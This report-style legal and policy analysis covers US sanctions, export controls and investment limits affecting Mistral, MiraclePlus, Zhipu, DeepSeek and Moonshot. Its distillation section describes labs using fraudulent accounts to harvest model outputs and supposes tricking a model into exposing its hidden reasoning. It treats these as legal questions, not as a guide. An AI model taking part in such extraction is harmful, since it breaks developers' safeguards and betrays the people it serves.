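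That step would face little legal obstacle, since orders of this kind usually cover foreigners who give a blocked party significant support. The obstacles are political, and OFAC would probably send a private warning first. Mistral would have strong reason to comply, because its business with Microsoft and its supply of chips are worth more than any maintenance contract. The EU blocking statute would forbid Mistral to comply only if the statute's annex listed the American measure.

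A blocked customer, such as a refinery, could still download one of Mistral's open-weight models and run it without the company's help. OFAC would find it hard to treat a model published for everyone as a service to that customer. It could much more easily treat paid support or custom training as a service.

Refusing the International Criminal Court would be more awkward for Mistral. The company tells governments that they need a supplier Washington can't cut off, and the court is the best-known European institution to have needed one. OFAC does not usually punish foreigners for business that it allows Americans to do, so its licence for enterprise software might reduce the risk of serving the court, although the United States can withdraw the licence.

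### If Washington barred American investment

An investment ban would stop American funds from buying new Mistral shares. Depending on its wording, it might also stop them from lending to the company or require them to sell what they hold. Mistral could still buy Nvidia chips, serve American customers and use dollars.

The Treasury's outbound investment rules are aimed at China and do not cover an ordinary French company. A new IEEPA order banning American investment in Mistral would need a national emergency that plausibly covered a French AI company. American venture funds, BlackRock and Nvidia would object, since the ban would reduce the value of their shares in Mistral. The EU might treat the ban as economic coercion.

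A ban would have hurt Mistral far more in 2023, when the American firms Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz led one of its early rounds. ASML alone supplied about three-quarters of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in 2025. The Scaleup Europe Fund, worth roughly €5 billion, exists so that large European technology companies do not have to raise money abroad, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral could probably replace its American shareholders' money in a round no larger than those it has raised so far.

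Mistral would have more trouble financing a gigawatt of data center capacity. American investors are the largest source of money for AI infrastructure, and a ban would also prevent them from buying shares if Mistral went public, which it regards as an option for later.

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, has already listed without American investors. In December 2021, days before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American buyers and raised about $740 million before the end of the month. Chinese state-backed investors bought a large part of the offer. The Scaleup Europe Fund and Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, might similarly buy shares in Mistral, though the sums would be much larger.

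### If Washington blocked Mistral outright

Blocking would cause the most damage on the first day. Microsoft would have to stop paying for computing power and remove Mistral's models from its platforms. Nvidia would have to stop deliveries and technical support, and American staff would have to stop work. American shareholders would be unable to sell their shares. OFAC could license exceptions, and would have an obvious reason to do so for Microsoft.

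European businesses with no American link could lawfully keep dealing with Mistral, but many of its customers are large international companies. HSBC and BNP Paribas need dollars, and Airbus needs American parts. Such customers would have to consider whether buying from Mistral exposed them to secondary sanctions. Mistral's lenders would have the same concern about the loan.

The chips already in Mistral's data centres would keep working, and so would models on customers' own machines. Mistral says most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud environments. A French ministry with a model on its own servers could use it for years, though with fewer improvements. A customer running the model on an American cloud might have to move it. Mistral could keep training on its existing hardware, with French electricity and staff, while its competitors bought newer chips.

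Mistral might run out of money before the hardware became obsolete. It planned to spend about €1 billion on research and development in 2026 and aimed for about the same in revenue. The French state could keep it operating, as a customer or shareholder, but would have to replace Microsoft's money and perhaps the banks'.

To sanction Mistral legally, the president would need an order whose grounds covered the company, and the most conceivable ground is cyber activity. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's models could find all the software vulnerabilities publicly credited to Anthropic's Mythos. He was speaking as a competitor and accused an American rival of marketing through fear. But a month later, the US government treated Anthropic's most capable models as too dangerous for foreigners to use. If officials believed Mensch, they might worry more about a French company that publishes such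 models for anyone to download.

Developing a capable model is very different from carrying out or supporting an attack, and blocking Mistral, which supplies the French armed forces, would be an extraordinary act against an ally. Microsoft and Nvidia would also lose a customer. The sanctions on judges in The Hague show that the United States is willing to block Europeans, but unlike Mistral, those judges had no American shareholders to lobby for them.

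The Commerce Department could hurt Mistral less drastically by putting the company on the Entity List or by privately telling Nvidia that sales to it need a licence. Either step would cut off new chips without freezing any money. The legal barrier is relatively low compared with the other available measures, since neither step requires a national emergency, but the long-term damage would be serious.

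### How Mistral sells independence

Mistral offers its customers control over their data, models, computing and finished systems. They can run a model on their own servers, rent machines from Mistral or disconnect from the internet. Its market includes European governments that will not put sensitive data on American clouds, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* (2026).

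Mensch estimated from memory that public bodies provided about 20 per cent of Mistral's software revenue in May, and French ones about 10 per cent. The French bodies include the armed forces, the national employment agency and Caisse des Dépôts, a state financial institution. According to Electron Libre's *Mistral AI*, Caisse des Dépôts is buying expertise and computing capacity as well as access to the tools. Luxembourg has a framework contract with Mistral for its central government and became a shareholder in September.

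The argument is also meant for industry. Mistral's customers include TotalEnergies, CMA CGM, Airbus and Stellantis, which now owns Peugeot. All four, or their predecessors, lost business in Iran in 2018 because of American measures. Their managers know from experience that Washington can end a lawful European contract, though none of the companies appears to have given this as its reason for choosing Mistral.

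Mistral sells the same idea outside Europe. In August 2026 it announced a partnership with the Saudi company HUMAIN to develop what it calls sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia and the region (Mistral AI, *Mistral x HUMAIN*, 2026).

### Did the June directive raise demand?

The June directive, which made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide, gave Mistral a strong sales argument. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that having only one option is never a good idea, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The research firm Gartner warned that governments would probably block access to other models. In September, Mensch said companies were shifting to open models for critical work, partly because they worried about continuity, according to a summary by CEO Interviews.

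There is little evidence that this produced sales. Caisse des Dépôts, Luxembourg and the French armed forces were already customers in May. The EU had announced its plan for technological independence shortly before the directive. Microsoft signed its deal with Mistral less than six weeks after the directive, and companies rarely negotiate a contract worth billions that quickly.

Mistral's revenue forecasts do not show a jump either. In May Mensch was aiming for €1 billion of revenue by the end of the year. In September Bergqvist said the company was on track for $1 billion (about €860 million) of annual recurring revenue. The two measures may differ, but a surge in orders over the summer should have pushed the forecast up. The company's valuation rose by about 80 per cent in the year to September, but sales were already growing fast before June. The directive probably made customers more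 willing to consider Mistral, but large organisations can take a year or more to change suppliers.

Those who want an alternative to American AI may also struggle to find one that is good enough. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that no other country was close enough in chips or data centres to make Washington reconsider. daily.dev's *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire*, a summary of a Forbes article, notes that Mistral trails its American rivals on benchmarks. A company that needs the strongest model for cyber defence may therefore choose an American one and accept the risk of losing access to it.

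### Is its independence real?

The case that Mistral's independence is real starts with what happened to Anthropic's customers. Commerce could order Anthropic to cut off foreigners because Anthropic is an American company with American technology. It has no comparable authority over a model that a French company trained in France, unless it revives or creates a rule covering models made abroad. Even then, it could not delete copies from customers' servers. Stanciuc adds that manufacturers, not American venture funds, led Mistral's last two funding rounds.

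Some see Mistral as only partly independent because of its supply chain. cloudmagazin (2026) notes that Microsoft still handles integration and compliance in the July deal. A hospital that reaches a French data centre through Azure would lose that service if Washington ordered Microsoft to stop providing it. Mistral's public affairs director, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told the inquiry that a sovereign cloud must be free of foreign control and that its data must never fall under American jurisdiction. The hospital's arrangement would have trouble meeting those conditions. An order to Microsoft would not affect the hospital if it ran the model on its own servers.

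Mensch told the inquiry that Europe obviously could not compete without outside suppliers. He aims to give Europe something that others want to buy, so that it has leverage when they threaten to withhold what it needs. Microsoft now needs Mistral's data centres, which gives Europe a little of that leverage. ASML probably gives it more, because the factories that make Nvidia's chips cannot do without ASML's machines.

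## MiraclePlus and Zhisuan: US financial sanctions over stolen AI trade secrets

On 19 October 2026, the United States imposed blocking sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a small AI company, and MiraclePlus, a well-known start-up investor based in Beijing. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, founded Zhisuan in 2023. He had also joined a programme that MiraclePlus runs for new companies. The State Department said Zhisuan had taken part in or benefited from the theft of Google's trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had supported the theft by giving Zhisuan seed money in exchange for shares. MiraclePlus denies that it invested.

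The United States blocked both companies directly for their own alleged conduct. The case against MiraclePlus still resembles a secondary sanction, because it concerns a deal in yuan between two Chinese companies. But Zhisuan was not under sanctions when they signed an agreement in 2023, so checking its name against OFAC's lists would not have helped MiraclePlus.

### The criminal case against Ding

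Between May 2022 and April 2023, while working at Google, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described chips and systems that Google uses for AI computing. Prosecutors said he pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

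During the same period, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of another Chinese start-up, and he later founded Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. To show this intent, prosecutors cited his application to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, in which he said he would help China obtain internationally competitive computing power. On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of the espionage counts for lack of evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese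 government, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026), but the theft convictions stood.

Ding received a 12-month prison sentence. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press story. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

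The acquittal did not remove the legal basis for the sanctions, because the law behind them requires theft of trade secrets but not a link to a foreign government. It also does not require a criminal conviction, so the sanctions would not end automatically if Ding won his appeal, though the case for them would look much weaker.

### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

The Act became law on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to report to Congress on foreigners involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets, and to sanction those the report names unless a waiver is in the national interest. The theft must threaten US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, as Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains. The theft must also have happened on or after the day the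 Act became law, which rules out Ding's uploads in 2022 but not those in 2023.

The Act covers four groups of foreigners:

- Those who knowingly engaged in the theft or benefited from it. "Knowingly" includes people who should have known.
- Those who gave significant financial, material or technological support for the theft, or supplied certain goods or services connected with it.
- Companies that either of these groups owns or controls, and anyone acting on their behalf.
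- Chief executives and directors of companies that stole the secrets or supported the theft.

IANS reports the State Department's grounds for each of the October sanctions.

| Target | What it is | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | Ding's start-up | Knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft |
| Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management, known as MiraclePlus | Manager of the start-up programme and the funds | Supported the theft |
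| Phase I fund | Venture fund set up in 2020 | Owned or controlled by MiraclePlus |
| Phase II fund | Venture fund set up in 2022 | Owned or controlled by MiraclePlus |
| Zhiyuan Enterprise | Company wholly owned by the Phase I fund | Owned or controlled by MiraclePlus |

The Phase I fund has no reported dealings with Zhisuan, but its investors are in a blocked fund because of what its manager allegedly did with another fund.

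The president must choose at least five penalties for a company from a list of about a dozen. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) sets out the five chosen in this case.

| Penalty | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Blocking | All transactions with the company or its property under US jurisdiction, except importing goods |
| Loan limit | Loans and credit of more than $10 million in any 12 months from US financial institutions, with an exception in the Act |
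| Foreign exchange ban | Currency transactions under US jurisdiction in which the company has an interest |
| Bank transfer ban | Payments and transfers of credit under US jurisdiction that involve the company's interests |
| Investment ban | Purchases by US persons of significant amounts of the company's shares or debt |

Blocking makes the other four penalties largely redundant. Under the loan limit alone, an American bank could lend MiraclePlus $9 million, but blocking forbids any loan. The government may have added the others mainly to reach the required five.

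These are menu-based sanctions, which officials choose from options in a statute, and OFAC put the five companies on a separate list for them. China Money Network calls sanctions on that list "non-blocking", which is often true but is wrong here. American companies face nearly the same restrictions on dealing with MiraclePlus as if it were on the main list of blocked parties. A bank whose software checked only the main list would miss MiraclePlus.

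The Act also allows the government to put a company on the Entity List, but that was not among the penalties chosen in October.

### The first use of the Act

The government had used the Act once before. On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Matrix (which trades as Operation Zero) and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero is an exploit broker, which means it buys and sells ways of breaking into software. The case concerned hacking tools that an insider had stolen from an American company.

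Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* reports that the Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk, Matrix and several associates on the same day under an older executive order on cyber activity. This gave the government a second legal basis for blocking the broker. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft* describes the coordinated action as a sign that the administration would act against trade secret theft more broadly.

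Operation Zero traded in stolen tools, so sanctioning it was a fairly obvious use of the law. Sanctioning MiraclePlus went much further, because the government has published no evidence that the firm knew about Ding's theft.

### Did MiraclePlus support the theft?

MiraclePlus resembles the American accelerator Y Combinator. It invests in new companies on standard terms, coaches them for about three months and then presents them to other investors. It has backed more than 500 early-stage companies, according to *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

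On 20 October, MiraclePlus said that it had not invested in Zhisuan, that nobody had contacted it before the sanctions and that it was trying to have them lifted (TMTPost, *奇绩创坛回应被美国制裁*, 2026). Chinese company records support its denial that it invested. Zhisuan was registered on 17 October 2023, and Ding is still its only registered shareholder.

But the court file in Ding's case contains an investment agreement, dated 20 November 2023, in which MiraclePlus's Phase II fund agrees to pay 5.026 million yuan, about $700,000, for 7 per cent of Zhisuan. Huxiu suggests that the two sides may have signed the agreement without completing the deal. That would reconcile the documents, although neither MiraclePlus nor the State Department has publicly confirmed it.

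If MiraclePlus never paid, the government would have to rely mainly on the other help MiraclePlus gave, such as the chance to present Zhisuan at one of its events. That help hardly seems like significant support for a theft.

Even a completed investment would raise a timing problem, because Ding uploaded the files months before the agreement. The government's best answer is that the theft continued, since Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after signing with MiraclePlus, and hoped to profit from them through Zhisuan. However, the Act refers to support for the theft, and funding a company that may later use stolen information is at most indirect support. The public explanation of the sanctions also does not show that Zhisuan built anything with Google's files.

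MiraclePlus could not avoid sanctions by proving its ignorance alone, because the Act's ground for sanctioning supporters does not contain the word "knowingly". Huxiu objects that seed investors decide quickly and that founders are often unwilling to reveal how their technology works. This is fair for most start-ups, but less so for Zhisuan if Ding was openly promising to reproduce Google's systems, since an investor who heard that pitch had good reason to ask what he had brought from Google.

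MiraclePlus was not a party to the criminal case and had no hearing before it was sanctioned. It can ask the government to remove it from the sanctions list or challenge the decision in an American court. Such challenges are difficult, but in 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to suspend an American investment ban that was based on weak evidence that the company was linked to the Chinese military.

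The sanctions probably changed little for Zhisuan, whose founder had faced criminal charges since March 2024. They matter more to foreign labs that recruit from American ones. The Act applies to any foreign person or company, so a lab in Paris could face sanctions if a new employee brought stolen files and the lab should have known it was benefiting from them.

### What happens to MiraclePlus's other start-ups

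Suppose the Phase II fund owns 7 per cent of a Chinese robotics start-up, a venture fund in California owns 15 per cent, and the founders and Chinese investors own the rest. OFAC's 50 percent rule would not block the start-up, even if the Phase I fund owned another 7 per cent. The start-up could keep its American customers, suppliers and employees.

The trouble comes when an American has to deal with MiraclePlus as a shareholder. These are the likely rules for the California fund if it has no licence:

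| What the California fund wants to do | Position under the October sanctions |
|---|---|
| Keep its shares | Allowed |
| Buy new shares from the start-up | Allowed, provided MiraclePlus receives none of the money |
| Buy MiraclePlus's shares | Forbidden |
| Sign a new shareholders' agreement with MiraclePlus | Forbidden |
| Help another investor buy MiraclePlus's shares | Forbidden |

The ban on signing agreements could delay an ordinary funding round. Existing shareholders commonly sign a revised agreement when new investors join and may have to give up a right to buy some of the new shares. The start-up's lawyers would need to complete the round without any American contracting with MiraclePlus or relying on its signature.

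If an American company bought the whole start-up for $100 million, MiraclePlus's 7 per cent would be worth $7 million. The buyer would have to pay that sum into a frozen account, if it could lawfully complete the purchase at all. The simplest solution would be for a Chinese investor to buy MiraclePlus's shares beforehand, in yuan and without American help. Because MiraclePlus would be selling under pressure, it might have to accept a low price.

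OFAC's General Licence 2 gives American co-investors until 12:01 am Washington time on 19 January 2027 to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus, its three linked entities and certain companies they majority-own. It allows only transactions ordinarily necessary for that purpose, which could include ending a contract with MiraclePlus but probably not a new funding round. The licence does not cover Zhisuan.

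The California fund must also comply with the Treasury's separate limits on American investment in Chinese AI, so it might be unable to invest in a Chinese AI start-up even if MiraclePlus sold its shares. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* reports the first fine under those rules, $200,000 against a company called Amidi in July 2026.

The sanctions name MiraclePlus's yuan funds but not its dollar funds, so American investors in the dollar funds may still hold their stakes. Those investors would have a problem if the blocked management company provided services to the dollar funds or controlled their decisions. According to Huxiu, the dollar funds' investors, banks and partners will still have to review their own compliance risks, and it is hard to say whether any will cut ties as a precaution. Huxiu adds that when the limits on American investment took effect,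 some American companies sent compliance questionnaires to Chinese partners that the rules did not cover, then suspended work with them.

### Is distillation theft of a trade secret?

In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese model makers over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models without permission, according to 新浪网's *六家中国AI企业遭遇美方蒸馏指责，商务部回应* (2026). Neither the February nor the October sanctions concerned distillation, so the government has not yet shown how the Act would apply to it.

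Ding's case was much simpler than one about distillation, because he copied documents that Google kept confidential. A lab that distils a model usually collects answers that the developer has agreed to sell, while the model's weights, source code and training data stay on the developer's servers.

The Act uses the criminal law's definition of a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable because others do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means. A model's answer to a customer's question about tax law would not qualify. The developer's stronger claim is that millions of answers together reveal how its model behaves, and that nobody could learn this from ordinary use.

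*Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 federal appeals court decision, gives that claim some support. The defendants had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that this could be misappropriation of a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote. The comparison is imperfect because those defendants were partly reconstructing the secret database the quotes came from, while a distilled model imitates the original's behaviour without reproducing its weights.

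The Chinese lab's best defence is that American trade secret law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. Distillation closely resembles reverse engineering. The developer's terms of use may forbid distillation, but breaking a rule against building a competing product is a breach of contract and not necessarily theft.

Deception would weaken the defence, because the law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of obtaining a trade secret. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The government would still need to identify a secret that the labs had obtained, since lying to buy something on general sale does not make it confidential.

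The case for sanctions would be strongest if a lab had tricked a model into outputting something the developer deliberately hides. Some developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to make distillation harder. A lab that extracted the full reasoning on a large scale would have taken information the developer had tried to keep secret.

The Act therefore probably does not cover a lab that only trains on answers it has paid for, but it might cover one that used fake accounts or extracted hidden reasoning. This distinction may not protect a Chinese lab much in practice, because the government can impose sanctions first and defend its reasoning in court later. The government could also use the executive order on cyber activity that it used against Operation Zero.

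If the government treated distillation as theft, the theory it used against MiraclePlus would also expose the lab's backers to sanctions. An investor that financed the training, or a cloud company that supplied the computing power, might have given significant support and could be sanctioned even if it didn't know where the training data came from.

House bill 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, would avoid much of this argument by addressing distillation directly. It would set up a process for identifying foreign actors that extract key technical features from closed American models and provide for sanctions against them. Officials would not have to show that a model's answers were trade secrets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026, but it has not become law.

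### Beijing's reply and its counter-sanctions laws

China's commerce ministry responded to the September accusations by calling distillation a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, including American ones. In a statement carried by TMTPost, it said that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own reports. It also criticised American companies for the broad geographical restrictions in their terms of use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a reason to act against Chinese AI companies.

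The reply is somewhat persuasive against the claim that distillation is wrong in itself, but less so as a defence of using fake accounts. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and their developers often permit others to build on them, so those developers may not object when an American company distils one.

The ministry condemned the October sanctions the day after they were announced and said China would take "necessary measures", without naming any. On 21 October it repeated its objections and protested against a US order for civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry urged Washington to use the two countries' official dialogue on AI.

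China has two main legal tools for responding. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government retaliate against foreigners who help make or carry out discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. The government can refuse them visas, freeze their property in China and forbid people in China to deal with them. The threat is serious for an American company with factories or customers in China, but weaker for Anthropic or OpenAI, which do not offer their models there.

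Article 12 of the same law forbids any organisation or individual to carry out such measures or help with them. A Chinese company harmed as a result can sue for compensation. Suppose MiraclePlus keeps yuan accounts at the Shanghai branch of one American bank and at a Chinese subsidiary of another. The branch is a US person and must freeze the money, which may expose it to a lawsuit in China. The subsidiary usually isn't a US person, so it may be free to keep the account open, and would have a weaker excuse than the branch if it closed it.

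The other tool is a set of blocking rules that the commerce ministry issued in January 2021. They resemble the EU's blocking statute, but don't have a fixed list of the foreign laws they cover. A Chinese company must report within 30 days if a foreign measure stops it from doing normal business with a third country. The ministry can then order people in China not to comply with the measure. A company may ask for an exemption, but one that disobeys the order can be fined or sued for damages.

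The blocking rules target secondary sanctions, so they fit MiraclePlus's case badly. The October sanctions mainly cut it off from Americans, which involves no third country. The rules would be more relevant if a bank in Singapore refused MiraclePlus's business for fear of US sanctions. Even then, the ministry would have little power over the bank unless the bank also operated in China.

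## Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek: Chinese labs under US trade restrictions

Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek are among China's leading developers of open-weight models. The Treasury has threatened Chinese labs with sanctions over distillation, but it does not appear to have blocked any of these three. The three already face export controls and investment limits, and their Entity List status is one important difference between the labs.

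| Lab | Main models | Position on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | GLM | On the list since January 2025 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Officials approved it for listing in 2025, but the administration was holding back in June 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Does not appear to be on the list |

### What the Entity List changes

The Commerce Department added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to the Entity List in the last days of the Biden administration, saying that their AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Suppliers need a licence to provide the companies with even ordinary servers and commercial software covered by US export rules, and Commerce reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The rules do not cover freely published software, so Zhipu's engineers can still use American open-source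 programming tools.

US controls already kept the most advanced chips from every company in China, so Zhipu's listing matters more for slightly less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Under a January 2026 policy in the Federal Register, Commerce can license sales of some of these chips to China, as long as shipments of each product stay below half of what American customers receive. Buyers must also stop prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. If Beijing allowed a Chinese cloud company to buy such chips, Moonshot or DeepSeek could therefore rent them, but the cloud company would have to refuse Zhipu.

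DeepSeek would lose that option if Commerce listed it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for listing. The Trump administration then held off, wary of raising tensions with Beijing. A senior State Department official had earlier accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Moonshot could be among the unnamed companies.

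The evidence against DeepSeek presumably did not weaken between the committee's decision and June. DeepSeek's position depends on trade talks it has no part in, and suppliers and investors have to allow for Commerce listing it at short notice.

*US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the professor Hu Qimu, who welcomed the delay and argued that such lists only speed up China's efforts to do without American technology. Zhipu's experience gives that argument some support. In January 2026 it said it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips. But that month it also limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it was short of computing power, a problem Chinese chips had not solved.

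Trade talks have also held up the affiliates rule, which would extend the Entity List to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused the rule as part of a truce with China, and the pause now runs until 10 January 2027.

If the rule returns, a majority-owned Zhipu subsidiary in Singapore will face the same licence requirement as Zhipu. For now, an American supplier can sell ordinary servers to an unlisted subsidiary, provided it does not know that they will end up with Zhipu. Advanced chips would need a licence whether or not the rule returns, because separate controls cover Chinese-owned companies wherever they are.

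### What American investors may hold

The Entity List does not by itself stop Americans from owning Zhipu's shares. The Treasury's outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, are more of an obstacle. They depend partly on how many operations a company uses to train a model. An American fund must report an investment in a Chinese developer that trains a model with more than 10²³ operations, and may not invest in one that uses more than 10²⁵.

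A common estimate of the total is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. (A token is a short piece of text, and active parameters are the part of a model that it uses for any one token.) The labs' own published figures give these results for three of their earlier models:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
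| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

All three models were between the two thresholds, so their size alone would have made an American investment reportable but not illegal. A successor to any of them that used three and a half times as much computing power would exceed the upper threshold, and the labs' newest models may well exceed it already.

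American venture funds could not invest in Zhipu in 2025, because the Treasury's rules forbid investment in a company on the Entity List even if its models exceed only the lower threshold. The rules make an exception for publicly traded shares, including those on foreign exchanges. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year after Commerce put it on the Entity List, and raised about $560 million. American funds can now buy its shares on the exchange, as long as they get no special rights over the company.

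DeepSeek needed less outside funding in its early years because High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by its founder, paid for its research. Moonshot relied on investment from Chinese technology companies, especially Alibaba, which disclosed a stake of about 36 per cent in 2024. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. The list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and does not block Alibaba or forbid Americans to own its shares. The affiliates rule would not extend the listing to Moonshot.

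### SenseTime's share sale

A stricter ban would also cover publicly traded shares, as the Treasury's ban on SenseTime did. Commerce put SenseTime, which develops facial recognition software, on the Entity List in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but the company kept raising money, some of it from Americans. In December 2021, just before SenseTime's Hong Kong share sale, the Treasury added it to a separate list of companies linked to China's military or surveillance industries and gave Americans who already held its shares a year to sell them.

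Ten days later, SenseTime relaunched the sale without American buyers. Investors who had committed in advance, several of them Chinese state funds, increased their purchases from about $450 million to more than $510 million, over two-thirds of the $740 million sale.

The rescue worked at first, but SenseTime's shares lost almost half their value in one day in June 2022, when early investors could first sell. The company was making heavy losses, so the American ban was at most part of the reason for the fall. SenseTime has still sold new shares several times since.

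Zhipu is better placed than SenseTime was, because it already has the money from its listing. If the Treasury imposed the same ban, Zhipu's American shareholders would have to sell and its next share sale would depend on buyers in China, the Gulf and elsewhere. That would probably raise its cost of capital without stopping its research. But Zhipu's funding needs are growing, and state funds can't support every Chinese lab.

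### How Chinese labs came to rent chips abroad

The US government has been more successful at restricting Chinese labs' access to chips than their access to capital, but the labs got around the export controls by renting chips and using them remotely. US export rules cover the shipment of a chip, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long said that remote use was generally not an export.

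In 2023 BIS closed the simplest route, in which a Chinese company buys chips for its own data centre in another country. Exporters have since needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. BIS repeated the requirement in May 2026, apparently because some exporters thought it had lapsed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS also said genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

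The labs' remaining option was to rent chips outside China. A company in Singapore or Malaysia that was not Chinese-owned could buy Nvidia servers, install them in a local data centre and lease them to a lab whose engineers logged in from Beijing.

*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes one such supplier, Megaspeed International. The Singapore-based company provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, which would be smuggling rather than renting. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

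Moonshot seems to have relied heavily on rented chips. The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*.

### What the rule of November 2026 requires

The Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November aims to end this trade. It requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies on a large scale, which lets Commerce avoid the old argument about whether remote use is an export. The House has passed a bill to settle that argument, but it has not become law. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of findings by the research firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the licence requirement applies to the chips.

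Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and roughly 750 of them reach the threshold. Cornelißen puts the figure for the newer B200 at 330 chips.

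Large training runs typically achieve about 40 per cent of a chip's top speed. At that rate, 750 H100s could repeat the training of Kimi K2 in just under four months, but a run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than a year. A lab also needs chips for the experiments that come before the main run and for serving its users, so under the threshold Moonshot would have a small research cluster and would be very unlikely to train a frontier model on it.

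Moonshot could not stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of several data centres if it wanted to train a single model across them. It would need to network the sites to work as one, and the rule adds together the chips at such sites. The threshold also appears to combine all the Chinese customers at a site, so two labs renting 400 chips each would exceed it.

Several other provisions affect Chinese labs and their suppliers:

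- Operators must find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A lab that moved its headquarters out of China, as the start-up Manus did, would still fall under the rule if its ultimate parent stayed behind.
- A data centre cannot buy chips for a German carmaker and later switch them to Moonshot, because a change of use can require a licence too.
- Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, which helps companies such as ByteDance but not a lab that trains language models.
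- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions".

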